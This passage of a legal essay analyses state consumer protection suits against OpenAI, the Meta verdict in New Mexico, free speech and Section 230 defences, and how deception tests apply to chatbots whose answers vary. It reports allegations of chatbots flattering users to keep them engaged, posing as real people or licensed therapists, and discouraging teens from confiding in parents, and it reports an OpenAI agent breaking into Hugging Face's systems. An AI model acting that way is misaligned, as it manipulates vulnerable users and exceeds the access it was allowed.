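OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), Florida had cited the federal children's privacy law as part of its state claim but had not sued under it. In September the judge sent the case back to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that she found no federal jurisdiction over a state consumer protection claim that relies on a breach of federal law, and that federal law did not completely displace the state's claims. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was careless.

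On September 28 Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* still listed the motion as undecided in mid-November.

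The two requests differ in how definite they are, which mattered in *LabMD*. A ban on serving minors is definite, although OpenAI would need a way to check ages. Florida also asks for a permanent order against every practice listed in its complaint, including offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing". A judge would have to decide after each new model whether the testing had been adequate. The state court isn't bound by the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, but under Florida's statute judges must give great weight to federal decisions about Section 5.

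### The suits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that each state filed in its own courts, but the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

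According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, and a secondary charge concerns its collection of children's data. The states' examples of harm include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, support for delusions, and poor tax advice. The states also argue that OpenAI made its models flattering and human-like to keep people using them. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced that it was suing OpenAI for deceiving Arizonans about the safety of ChatGPT. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

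These cases therefore rely on what OpenAI claimed at least as much as on how carefully it acted. The states allege careless conduct, including releases without enough safety testing, but they use much of it to show that the safety claims were false. Iowa went further and added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Part of the background to that count is a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The count can succeed even if no consumer read a false statement, which makes it one of the clearest uses of reasonable care in the October suits.

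The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They have also asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are "aligned with human values", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). After *LabMD*, a federal appeals court seems very unlikely to uphold an order in those words.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the protections did not work as intended. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may predate the new version. Evidence about GPT-4o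 could still support penalties for past conduct, but a court deciding what OpenAI must change would need evidence about the company's current models.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these state suits by early December 2026.

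### The $942 million result against Meta

The eight states are following New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which ended in a judgment of $942 million. Only $375 million of that, about 40%, came from consumer protection law. A jury imposed that sum in March 2026 under the state's Unfair Practices Act. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to put the other $567 million into a five-year fund to repair the harm to children. This second phase concerned public nuisance, and the judge heard it without a jury (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026).

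The verdict is also a better precedent for suing over false claims than over carelessness. DW reports that the jury found Meta had misled the public. According to a state briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, New Mexico presented the case as about Meta's design choices as well as its public statements, but the statements gave the jury something definite to call false.

Biedscheid's order requires Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots and put warnings on its platforms. It covers only New Mexico, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that Meta said it would appeal. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* notes that the judge refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. States may meet the same reluctance if they ask a court to supervise how OpenAI trains its models.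 Meta's separate settlement with nearly every other state, worth up to $18 billion, gives attorneys general another reason to try the approach on OpenAI, but a settlement doesn't decide any question of law.

### Negligence without proof of individual causation

Critics of the approach object that "reasonable care" is negligence law without its hardest part, which is proving that the defendant's carelessness caused the plaintiff's injury. Under the unfairness test, an agency has to show only that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers in general. A company could therefore lose without anyone showing that a particular person would have been safe if it had acted differently.

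The Eleventh Circuit made this connection too in *LabMD*, identifying the common law of negligence as the source of the duty that the FTC was enforcing. OpenAI's strongest defence is also likely to concern causation. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information. OpenAI will probably also argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT.

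Supporters can answer that the federal test requires the practice as a whole to have caused the injury, and that proving causation for each customer works badly when errors occur by chance. Suppose a better model would have cut the shop's false answers about sale returns from 300 to 200. Each of the 300 customers would have had only a one-in-three chance of getting the right answer from the better model. Civil claims must be shown to be more likely true than not, so all 300 would lose, although the shop's choice of model caused about 100 of the false answers. If the better model would have cut the errors to 100, each customer's chance would be two in three, and all 300 could win, including about 100 whom the better model would also have misinformed. Comparing the total number of false answers under each model avoids both mistakes.

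An agency must also meet conditions that someone suing for negligence does not, such as showing that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. An order about future conduct, which is normally all the FTC gets, doesn't need to identify who would have escaped harm if the company had taken reasonable care. Wyndham's guests would have struggled to prove which fraudulent charge came from which break-in, but it would be odd if that had prevented the FTC from making the company improve its passwords.

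The reply is weaker when a state seeks money. Florida wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and under its statute a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair. Over millions of conversations, such penalties could exceed any harm that the state could trace to OpenAI's carelessness. A court need not match the penalties to individual losses, because they punish conduct, but a judge should at least want good evidence of how much injury the practice caused. To collect damages for particular deaths, though, Florida should have to prove that OpenAI's breach of duty was the proximate cause of the harm, as it alleges in separate negligence counts.

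## The view that free speech law and Section 230 limit such claims

A state could prove every element of deception or unfairness and still lose if the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answer. The amendment bars the government from punishing most speech for its content, including much false speech. Many opponents of broad liability accept that the FTC may police a company's advertising for its chatbot, but they argue that it may not police what the chatbot tells people.

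### Why a false answer might have protection

The argument depends on a distinction between commercial speech and other speech. Commercial speech, which is mostly advertising, has limited protection, and the government may ban it if it is misleading. Other speech has much more protection, and the government can normally punish it for its content only by passing strict scrutiny. That test requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work, and few restrictions survive it.

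ICLE puts a chatbot's answers in the second group and relies on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made this a crime. Four justices wrote that there is no general First Amendment exception for false statements, only for certain historic categories such as fraud, defamation and perjury. They also wrote that the remedy for false speech is true speech.

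According to ICLE, if the FTC brought an unfairness charge against a company over inaccurate answers, it would be treating speech itself as the substantial injury and would face strict scrutiny. The charge would probably fail because critics can correct a false answer and users can switch to another chatbot. ICLE cites Google, which quickly revised its chatbot in February 2024 after a public outcry over false and ideologically charged output.

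Calling the false answer fraud would not help much. ICLE points to *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), in which the Supreme Court let Illinois sue professional fundraisers for fraud but stressed how much the state had to prove, including that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead donors. A hallucination could hardly meet that standard, because nobody intends it or knows about it in advance.

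Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), reach a similar conclusion in a joint comment to the FTC. They compare developers' choices about a model's training data, refinement and behavior with social media companies' choices about which posts to show, which the Supreme Court treated as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Court had already given full protection to video games, whose content depends on what the player does, so the groups argue that a chatbot's answers can be protected even though they vary between users. They add that users have a right to receive information, even information that the government considers false.

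The groups ask readers to imagine the FTC treating newspapers as it proposes to treat AI companies. The agency would announce that newspapers promise accuracy and that readers rely on the promise. Any paper with an undisclosed slant would then have to change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, said that judging the news was a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people".

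### Where the commenters disagree

All these comments responded to the 2026 proposed statement and oppose letting the FTC decide which answers are accurate. They agree much less on what should happen instead.

One disagreement concerns state AI laws. *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees with the FTC that Colorado's AI law violates free speech by pushing developers to change their models' output. But it says the FTC would be replacing many regulators of speech with one. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) also asks for federal action against the patchwork of state laws, while rejecting "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF deny that the FTC can displace state AI laws without Congress. ICLE agrees, although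 it thinks some state laws may be unconstitutional.

The commenters also differ on disclosure. The Constitution generally lets the government make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The three digital rights groups suggest that a law could use this power to require developers to publish basic technical facts about a model, or to publish its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives it). The system prompt already exists, so a company would not have to write anything new or confess to a bias. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. The groups would not yet require companies to publish benchmark scores, because they think current benchmarks are too unreliable, but they think benchmarks could help substantiate accuracy claims. Cato would prefer that the FTC teach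 people to judge AI answers for themselves.

Cato asks how the FTC would tell a hallucination from deliberate steering, and whether a company could escape liability by calling an output a mistake. The draft's exemption for hallucinations partly answers the second question but not the first. Sayyed is more cautious about the Constitution than the others. He thinks free speech law may protect choices about training a model, depending on the application, but says the Supreme Court has not decided this.

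EFF had earlier urged the FTC to treat every lie that a company's chatbot tells a customer as a violation of Section 5. In the joint comment, it says the FTC may not regulate "the substance of what their systems say". These positions are consistent only if EFF distinguishes a shop's customer-service chatbot from a general assistant. The joint comment allows for this distinction, since the groups accept that the FTC may pursue "specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries". A false answer about refunds that costs a customer $60 seems to qualify.

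### Ferguson and the Snap complaint

Andrew Ferguson made the free speech objection before he became FTC chairman, in a case about My AI, a chatbot that Snap launched in 2023 using OpenAI's technology. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the chatbot could recommend something to watch, suggest a recipe or help plan a trip. On January 16, 2025, days before the change of administration, the FTC announced that it had referred its complaint about the chatbot's risks to young users to the Justice Department.

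Ferguson did not vote on the Snap referral, though he is often described as dissenting. MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges* reports that the three Democratic commissioners approved it at a closed meeting that he and Holyoak, the other Republican, did not attend. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment". He gave no further reasons because the complaint was confidential, but promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed it. The department does not appear to have filed it.

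Snap made the same constitutional point and added that the complaint failed to identify any "tangible harm", according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap's AI Chatbot to Justice Department*. Without the complaint, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the FTC objected to particular answers, to the chatbot's design or to Snap's assurances about safety. Free speech law treats these three differently, so Ferguson's statement is better evidence of his general outlook than of which claims he would allow.

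Critics of the 2026 proposed statement now raise a version of Ferguson's own objection against him. He could reply that a developer that secretly distorts its model misdescribes its product, whereas a complaint about a chatbot's harmful answers is about speech. His critics would say the FTC can't show the distortion without first judging the answers.

### When an answer is commercial speech

The commenters write mainly about general assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok. Their argument is much weaker for the shop in the refund example. The usual core of commercial speech is a proposal of a transaction, and judges also consider whether the speech refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. When the shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 30 days to return sale boots, it states the terms of a sale. Similarly, a newspaper's full protection for its reporting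 does not extend to a false statement of its subscription price.

Whether the refund answer is commercial speech determines whether intent matters. ICLE's demand for proof of fraud applies to speech that would otherwise be fully protected. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and courts have upheld FTC orders against it for decades without proof of intent to mislead. If the refund answer is commercial speech, the shop's good faith is not a defence under either the First Amendment or Section 5.

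Even where an answer is not commercial, ICLE's argument about injury covers only claims that treat inaccurate information "alone" as an injury, which it says would probably fail. In the refund example, the injury is the refund that the customer didn't get. The FTC could also describe the unfair practice as the shop's refusal to honour what its chatbot told the customer, which is conduct, not speech. *Alvarez* concerned a lie that had not cost anyone money, and the four justices accepted that the government may restrict false claims made to obtain money. Two more justices agreed that the law was invalid but would have applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, so the case offers less support for protecting false speech than ICLE suggests.

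However, an agency can't avoid the First Amendment by calling speech something else. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court considered Colorado's ban on conversion therapy by licensed counsellors. Sayyed cites the decision for the rule that laws that discriminate by viewpoint are presumptively unconstitutional, even when they govern a professional's private conversation with a client. That rule would help a developer if a state punished it because its chatbot gave advice the state disliked. He also cites the decision as confirming that fraud remains outside strict scrutiny.

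An assistant's answer to a subscriber's medical question is hard to classify as commercial or noncommercial speech. The developer has a financial motive, but so does the publisher of a medical textbook, and the answer does not propose a sale. If the answer is noncommercial speech, a court would have to decide whether a state may impose liability for an error that the developer neither intended nor knew about.

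### Whether a model's output is speech at all

Before reaching any of those questions, a court might decide that the First Amendment doesn't apply. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the possibility in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out the company's own choice. She was less sure that "a human being with First Amendment rights" has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which ones are.

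Her doubt is especially relevant to random errors. Developers say that they shape their models through editorial judgment, and also that hallucinations are accidents. Both may be true, but the more accidental a false answer is, the harder it is to call it editorial judgment. If a company's chatbot gives the wrong return period 3% of the time, those wrong answers don't express the company's view on returns. Users' right to receive information doesn't depend on the developer's choices, so it is the better free speech argument here.

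A federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, was the first to face the question directly, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

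In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, though she let the company rely on its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. She found that the company had listed protected media, such as video games, but had not explained how a language model's output resembled them. Drawing on Barrett's opinion, she said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She left the question open, and the company could argue it again with evidence.

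According to the National Constitution Center, Garcia argued that speech requires intention, which machines lack, and the company replied that spoken or written words need not convey a particular message to be protected. The judge agreed that the intended-message rule is part of a test for conduct, such as burning a flag, but held that words must still express something to count as speech.

Garcia's claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act also survived. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that others claimed to be licensed therapists. The judge found that she had described these deceptions in enough detail and had alleged that her son believed the characters were real. Because she had not alleged that he believed any therapist was licensed, the claim rested on harm from the chatbots' human-like design. The judge treated the characters'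 claims about themselves as possible deception by the company, which supports the view that a chatbot's false answer is the company's own statement.

She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. Earlier courts had refused to treat the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as defective products.

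The case ended before anyone tested the evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle and that the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

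Free speech groups think the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* was wrong. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression calls her analysis "cursory" in its write-up of the case, and filed a brief arguing that courts have traditionally extended protection to new media. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide which answers AI may give. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that without protection nothing would stop the government from requiring chatbots to recognize only two genders.

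Branum's example is a good reason to protect chatbot output in general, but it doesn't show that every false answer deserves protection. A person with full free speech rights can still be liable for misstating the price of a car. A court could likewise hold that a model's output is speech and still allow ordinary deception claims over the terms of a sale.

Rulings since *Garcia* have gone against the technology companies, though they concern social media. On August 5, 2026, federal judge Edward Davila in California refused to block a state law restricting personalized feeds for children. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains that he compared the feeds to a mirror of each user's interests and found that they were not the platforms' own speech. The platforms have appealed. The mirror comparison fits a language model badly, because a model generates new sentences instead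 of passing on other people's posts.

A more relevant case is pending in federal court in Florida, where the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

### Section 230

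Section 230 is a separate, statutory defence. Its main provision bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* (Brown, 2026) gives the standard example, in which a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for it and Meta isn't. The defence applies to government suits under consumer protection law as well as private suits.

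If a customer wrongly claims in a review on a shop's website that sale goods can be returned after 30 days, Section 230 protects the shop, because the customer wrote the review. If the shop's chatbot makes the same claim, no one else has provided it. The statute also counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing content as its provider, and a company whose software wrote the claim seems to be at least partly responsible.

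AI companies could reply that a model only remixes words that other people wrote. According to the Daily Journal, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh answers that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has heard or read before, and people are still liable for the defamatory sentences they assemble. Another part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material, but it doesn't protect a company from liability for material it wrote.

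Trial courts have mostly distinguished between content that a platform's AI creates and content that its algorithms spread. On March 24, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg of California decided two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images from the scammers' instructions. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230, writing that the language was "still the creation of Meta" even though the scammers had prompted it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protected the company.

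Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads *Bouck* as suggesting that Section 230 does not cover new text from a model but may cover text that the model copies word for word from a source. A company whose chatbot quotes a customer's review exactly might therefore have a defence that it would lose if the chatbot summarized the review. The judge dismissed the *Bouck* victims' case in June for a different reason. It had become a claim that Meta made false statements about securities, and federal law bars bringing such a claim under state law.

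Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 ruling, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts. State courts have refused to let Section 230 block suits over product design. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's case over Instagram's features to continue, according to *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the defence to generative AI, at least when a company seeks early dismissal.

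The law is less clear when a user works hard to get a harmful answer. The law professor Jess Miers told Reason that it is difficult to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as joint creators. Neither idea applies to the 300 customers who asked the shop's chatbot a simple question about returns.

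The Section 230 and First Amendment defences also conflict. Section 230 requires a company to show that the words are somebody else's, while the editorial judgment argument treats them as the company's own expression. Crowell & Moring warn that a company whose AI adds to users' content could lose both defences if one court finds that the company helped create the text and another finds that the text is not its speech.

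### What an appeals court would have to decide

No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment protects a language model's answers. Companies that lose an early motion usually cannot appeal until there is a final judgment, and many settle first, as Character.AI did. The same wait applies to companies denied Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to let Meta immediately appeal a trial judge's decision denying it Section 230 protection.

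When a case arrives, the court will have to decide whose free speech right is at stake. If the developer has a right to speak through its model, it can raise that right against almost any claim about the model's answers. If the only right is the users' right to receive the answers, the developer could invoke it against a law that banned a chatbot or censored its opinions, but it would be much odder to invoke it against a user who is suing because the chatbot misled her.

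The court would also have to decide which answers are commercial speech. Few people would be surprised by a ruling that a shop's statement about refunds is commercial, but that ruling would not settle what happens when a general assistant gives a subscriber the wrong dose of a medicine. There, the court would have to decide whether consumer protection law can apply without proof that the company knew of the error. If the court required that proof, a developer would usually escape liability for the first false answer but might not after users had repeatedly reported the same error.

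A state might try to avoid these questions by suing over the developer's testing instead of the AI's answers. That works for some failures, such as missing age checks, but less well for false answers, because the state would struggle to show that testing was inadequate without pointing to the errors that better testing would have caught. An appeals court would have to decide whether relying on those errors makes the case about speech.

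The Florida shooting case may not settle much of this, even on appeal. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, and a court could decide the case on those grounds without reaching the First Amendment. A better test would be a suit by a subscriber who lost money relying on a false answer from a general assistant whose developer had made no specific promise about accuracy.

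## How the net impression test works when answers vary

If a deception claim survives the free speech and Section 230 defences, a court still has to decide what message consumers received. It uses the net impression test, which courts developed for messages that reach everyone in much the same words.

### How courts find the net impression

When a company makes a claim in plain words, the words establish the meaning, so nobody needs a survey to prove what "You have 30 days to return sale items" means. For an implied claim, the FTC relies on its own reading when it can and otherwise on outside evidence.

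The leading example is the Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992). Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices had five ounces of milk, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Kraft did use that much milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC read the advertisements itself and concluded they implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. It pointed to the word "so", which tied the milk to the calcium, and to pictures of milk rising to a five-ounce mark in a glass. Kraft argued that five commissioners could not reliably guess what ordinary viewers would infer, and that the FTC should always need outside evidence of an implied claim. The court disagreed and enforced the order.

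A message can be misleading even if its small print is accurate. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the Ninth Circuit ruled against sellers who had mailed out cheques for small amounts. The fine print explained that cashing one meant signing up for paid internet service, but the court found that the overall impression was still misleading.

The Sixth Circuit relied on survey evidence to decide *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017). ECM sold a plastic additive that it called "biodegradable", and the FTC said consumers took this to mean that the plastic would break down completely within five years. The FTC's expert collected nearly 29,000 responses online. The label raised the share of people who expected a plastic bottle to break down within five years from 13% to between 44% and 49%, an increase of 31 to 36 percentage points. ECM objected that such beliefs were unscientific,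 but the court held that the public's impression is what counts.

Chat logs, if the company keeps them, make one part of the test easier because they preserve the exact words each customer saw. Salespeople's spoken claims often leave no written record, so in the 1983 letter the FTC singled out consumer testimony as evidence of what those claims had meant.

### What share of consumers is enough

An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. In *Pom Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a case about health claims for pomegranate juice, the D.C. Circuit described the usual test as whether at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would understand the advertisement to make the claim.

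In the ECM case, the Sixth Circuit collected several figures. It had been unwilling to overturn the FTC in an earlier case about Firestone tyres, where an advertisement misled 10% or 15% of the buying public. In a 2005 decision against Telebrands, the FTC accepted a range of 10.5% to 17.3%. ECM's own expert found that 23% of his 400 respondents expected biodegradable things to decompose within five years, and the court said his survey alone was enough to support the FTC's finding. The FTC's survey results ranged from 20% to 36%, depending on the product. The FTC or a court found each of these shares sufficient, but none is a minimum, so it doesn't follow that 5% would be too few.

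### Three things a court could judge

Suppose 200,000 customers ask a retailer's chatbot about refunds in a year, and it misstates the refund policy to 1,000 of them (0.5%). Whether that is deception depends on what the court treats as the message.

A court could judge each answer separately, treating the message as one reply to one customer. Practically any reasonable person who received the false rule would believe it, so all 1,000 false answers are deceptive. The 199,000 correct answers are no defense, just as a shop can't excuse a false price tag by pointing to accurate tags on the same shelf. The comparison with salespeople supports this approach. Its drawback is that any error rate above zero exposes the retailer to liability. Even a chatbot that erred once in 100,000 answers would deceive two customers over the same 200,000 answers.

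Alternatively, a court could judge all the answers together, as if the retailer had sent one message to all 200,000 people. The share misled is then 0.5%, a twentieth of the lowest figure in the cases above. If a court required 10%, the retailer would be safe until it had misled 20,000 customers a year. The share would be smaller still, with no answers corrected, if the court counted every question the chatbot handles, including those about opening hours. If there are 2 million questions a year, the same 1,000 false answers are 0.05% of the total.

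The broadest approach is to judge the advertising, the interface and the answers together. The 1983 letter supports this, because the FTC wrote that it considers the entire transaction or course of dealing and quoted a court's advice to examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Every customer sees the same chat window on the refunds page, and nearly all would conclude that the chatbot knows the refund rules, which easily satisfies the significant minority test. Whether that conclusion is false when the chatbot is wrong once in 200 times depends on how reliable customers expect it to be. At that error rate, the retailer has a decent case that the conclusion is not false.

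Florida's suit against OpenAI combines advertising and answers in this way. The Florida Attorney General (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and complains that they do not disclose that it can be wrong. The complaint contrasts them with a study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. The comparison is loose, because the study covered several chatbots and did not test the kinds of tasks shown in the advertisements. The complaint also quotes wild claims from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, but these examples don't show how often ChatGPT makes such claims. To use this approach well, the state would need error rates on the tasks that OpenAI advertised.

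### Why the significant minority test does not transfer

The percentages in the older cases measure how many people took a false meaning from the same message. They help separate reasonable readings from eccentric ones. If only one reader in 200 misunderstands a sentence, the sentence is probably clear and that reader was probably careless.

When customers receive different messages, a low share of misled customers doesn't show that those customers were unreasonable. Suppose one shop sends the same accurate but clumsy leaflet to 200,000 people, and 1,000 misunderstand it. Another sends an accurate leaflet to 199,000 people and, because of a printing error, a false one to the other 1,000. Each shop has misled 0.5% of its customers. The first has a good defence, because 199 out of every 200 readers understood the leaflet. The second can't use that defence, because almost anyone who got the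 false leaflet would have been misled. The retailer with the chatbot is in the second shop's position. Its 1,000 misled customers read their answers correctly, so the 0.5% measures how often the chatbot errs, not whether the customers were reasonable.

The FTC has sometimes used language that suggests the number of consumers misled matters, rather than the percentage. In the 1960s, when considering cigarette warnings, it asked whether "a substantial body of consumers" would be misled to their detriment. A court might accept 1,000 people as a substantial body, however many others got the right answer.

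The significant minority test still works on answers that are accurate but badly worded. If the chatbot writes that the 14 days "run from dispatch" and a fifth of customers take this to mean delivery, the FTC can survey people about that sentence. But a model may express the same rule in hundreds of ways, and a survey about one wording is weak evidence about the others. Sayyed wants the FTC to prove implied claims company by company and representation by representation. That is reasonable for a few slogans, but if each wording of an answer is a separate representation, the FTC could never afford the surveys and in practice would have to rely on answers that were explicitly false.

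### When errors cluster

Chatbot errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 3,000 of the 200,000 customers ask about returning sale goods bought with a gift card. The chatbot gets 30% of these answers wrong, misleading 900 people, and misleads only 100 of the other 197,000. The overall error rate is still 0.5%.

Under the pattern approach, the retailer could now lose. A court that looked only at gift-card customers would find that the chatbot had misled 30% of them, well above the 10% to 17.3% in the Firestone and Telebrands cases. The rule on targeted groups gives some support to treating them as a separate audience, because the FTC gave children, the elderly and the terminally ill only as examples. But this stretches the rule a little, because the FTC was concerned with how a group understands a message, and gift-card customers understand refund rules like anyone else.

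The FTC also needs some limit on how finely it can divide customers. If it could define the group as "customers who got a false answer", the rate would always be 100%. Small groups can also show high error rates by chance. If the FTC split the 200,000 customers into 10,000 groups of 20, and the true error rate was 0.5% everywhere, about 45 groups would show an error rate of 10% or more. A sensible rule would define groups by what customers asked, before anyone looked at the errors, and require enough customers in each to rule out chance. The gift-card group would pass easily, because an error rate of 0.5% would produce about 15 false answers among 3,000 customers rather than 900.

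The clustering of errors also hurts the retailer if a court considers the interface and the answers together. The 1983 letter cites a case about a tonic for tiredness that worked only for the small minority of people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. The FTC held that this limit was material. A retailer makes a similar omission if it invites every kind of refund question without mentioning that its chatbot gets three in ten gift-card questions wrong.

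If a court judges each answer separately, clustering does not change how many answers are deceptive. But clustering makes it harder for the retailer to claim that it could not have known, because a short test of gift-card questions would have exposed most of the problem. Ten such questions would produce at least one false answer about 97% of the time.

### One false answer or a practice

Section 5 forbids unfair or deceptive "acts or practices", so a single act could be enough. No court appears to have said how many false statements make a practice, and the FTC did not set a number in its 1983 policy statement on deception. But many of the FTC's examples involve repetition, including "systematically defective" products, a seller that failed to consistently meet its delivery guarantees, and a complaint alleging that Ford concealed a widespread engine defect.

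Other cases show that a practice can be deceptive without affecting most customers. One car dealer argued that its contracts disclosed that credit life insurance was optional. The FTC rejected this defence because salespeople had, "in some instances", talked customers into ignoring the contract. In the 1954 encyclopedia case, the FTC proved about one lie for every 5,000 sales. The retailer's chatbot errs at 25 times that rate, although the salesmen's actual rate was surely higher than the FTC proved.

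The best argument that scattered chatbot errors form a practice is that they all come from the retailer's continuing decision to let a particular model, with particular instructions, answer refund questions unchecked. But by that argument, running any chatbot is a practice from the first day, which doesn't establish that the practice is deceptive. A court would still have to choose between counting the people misled and measuring the error rate. Evidence that the retailer knew about the errors and left the chatbot running would make that choice easier.

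The FTC also has a policy of looking closely before it sues over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. Sayyed argues that many AI services fit this description, but accepts that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. A refund answer is one of the harder ones, because the customer usually discovers the error when the retailer refuses the refund, after the 14 days have passed.

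### Similar symptoms, opposite advice

A medical experiment shows how much depends on the person asking. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

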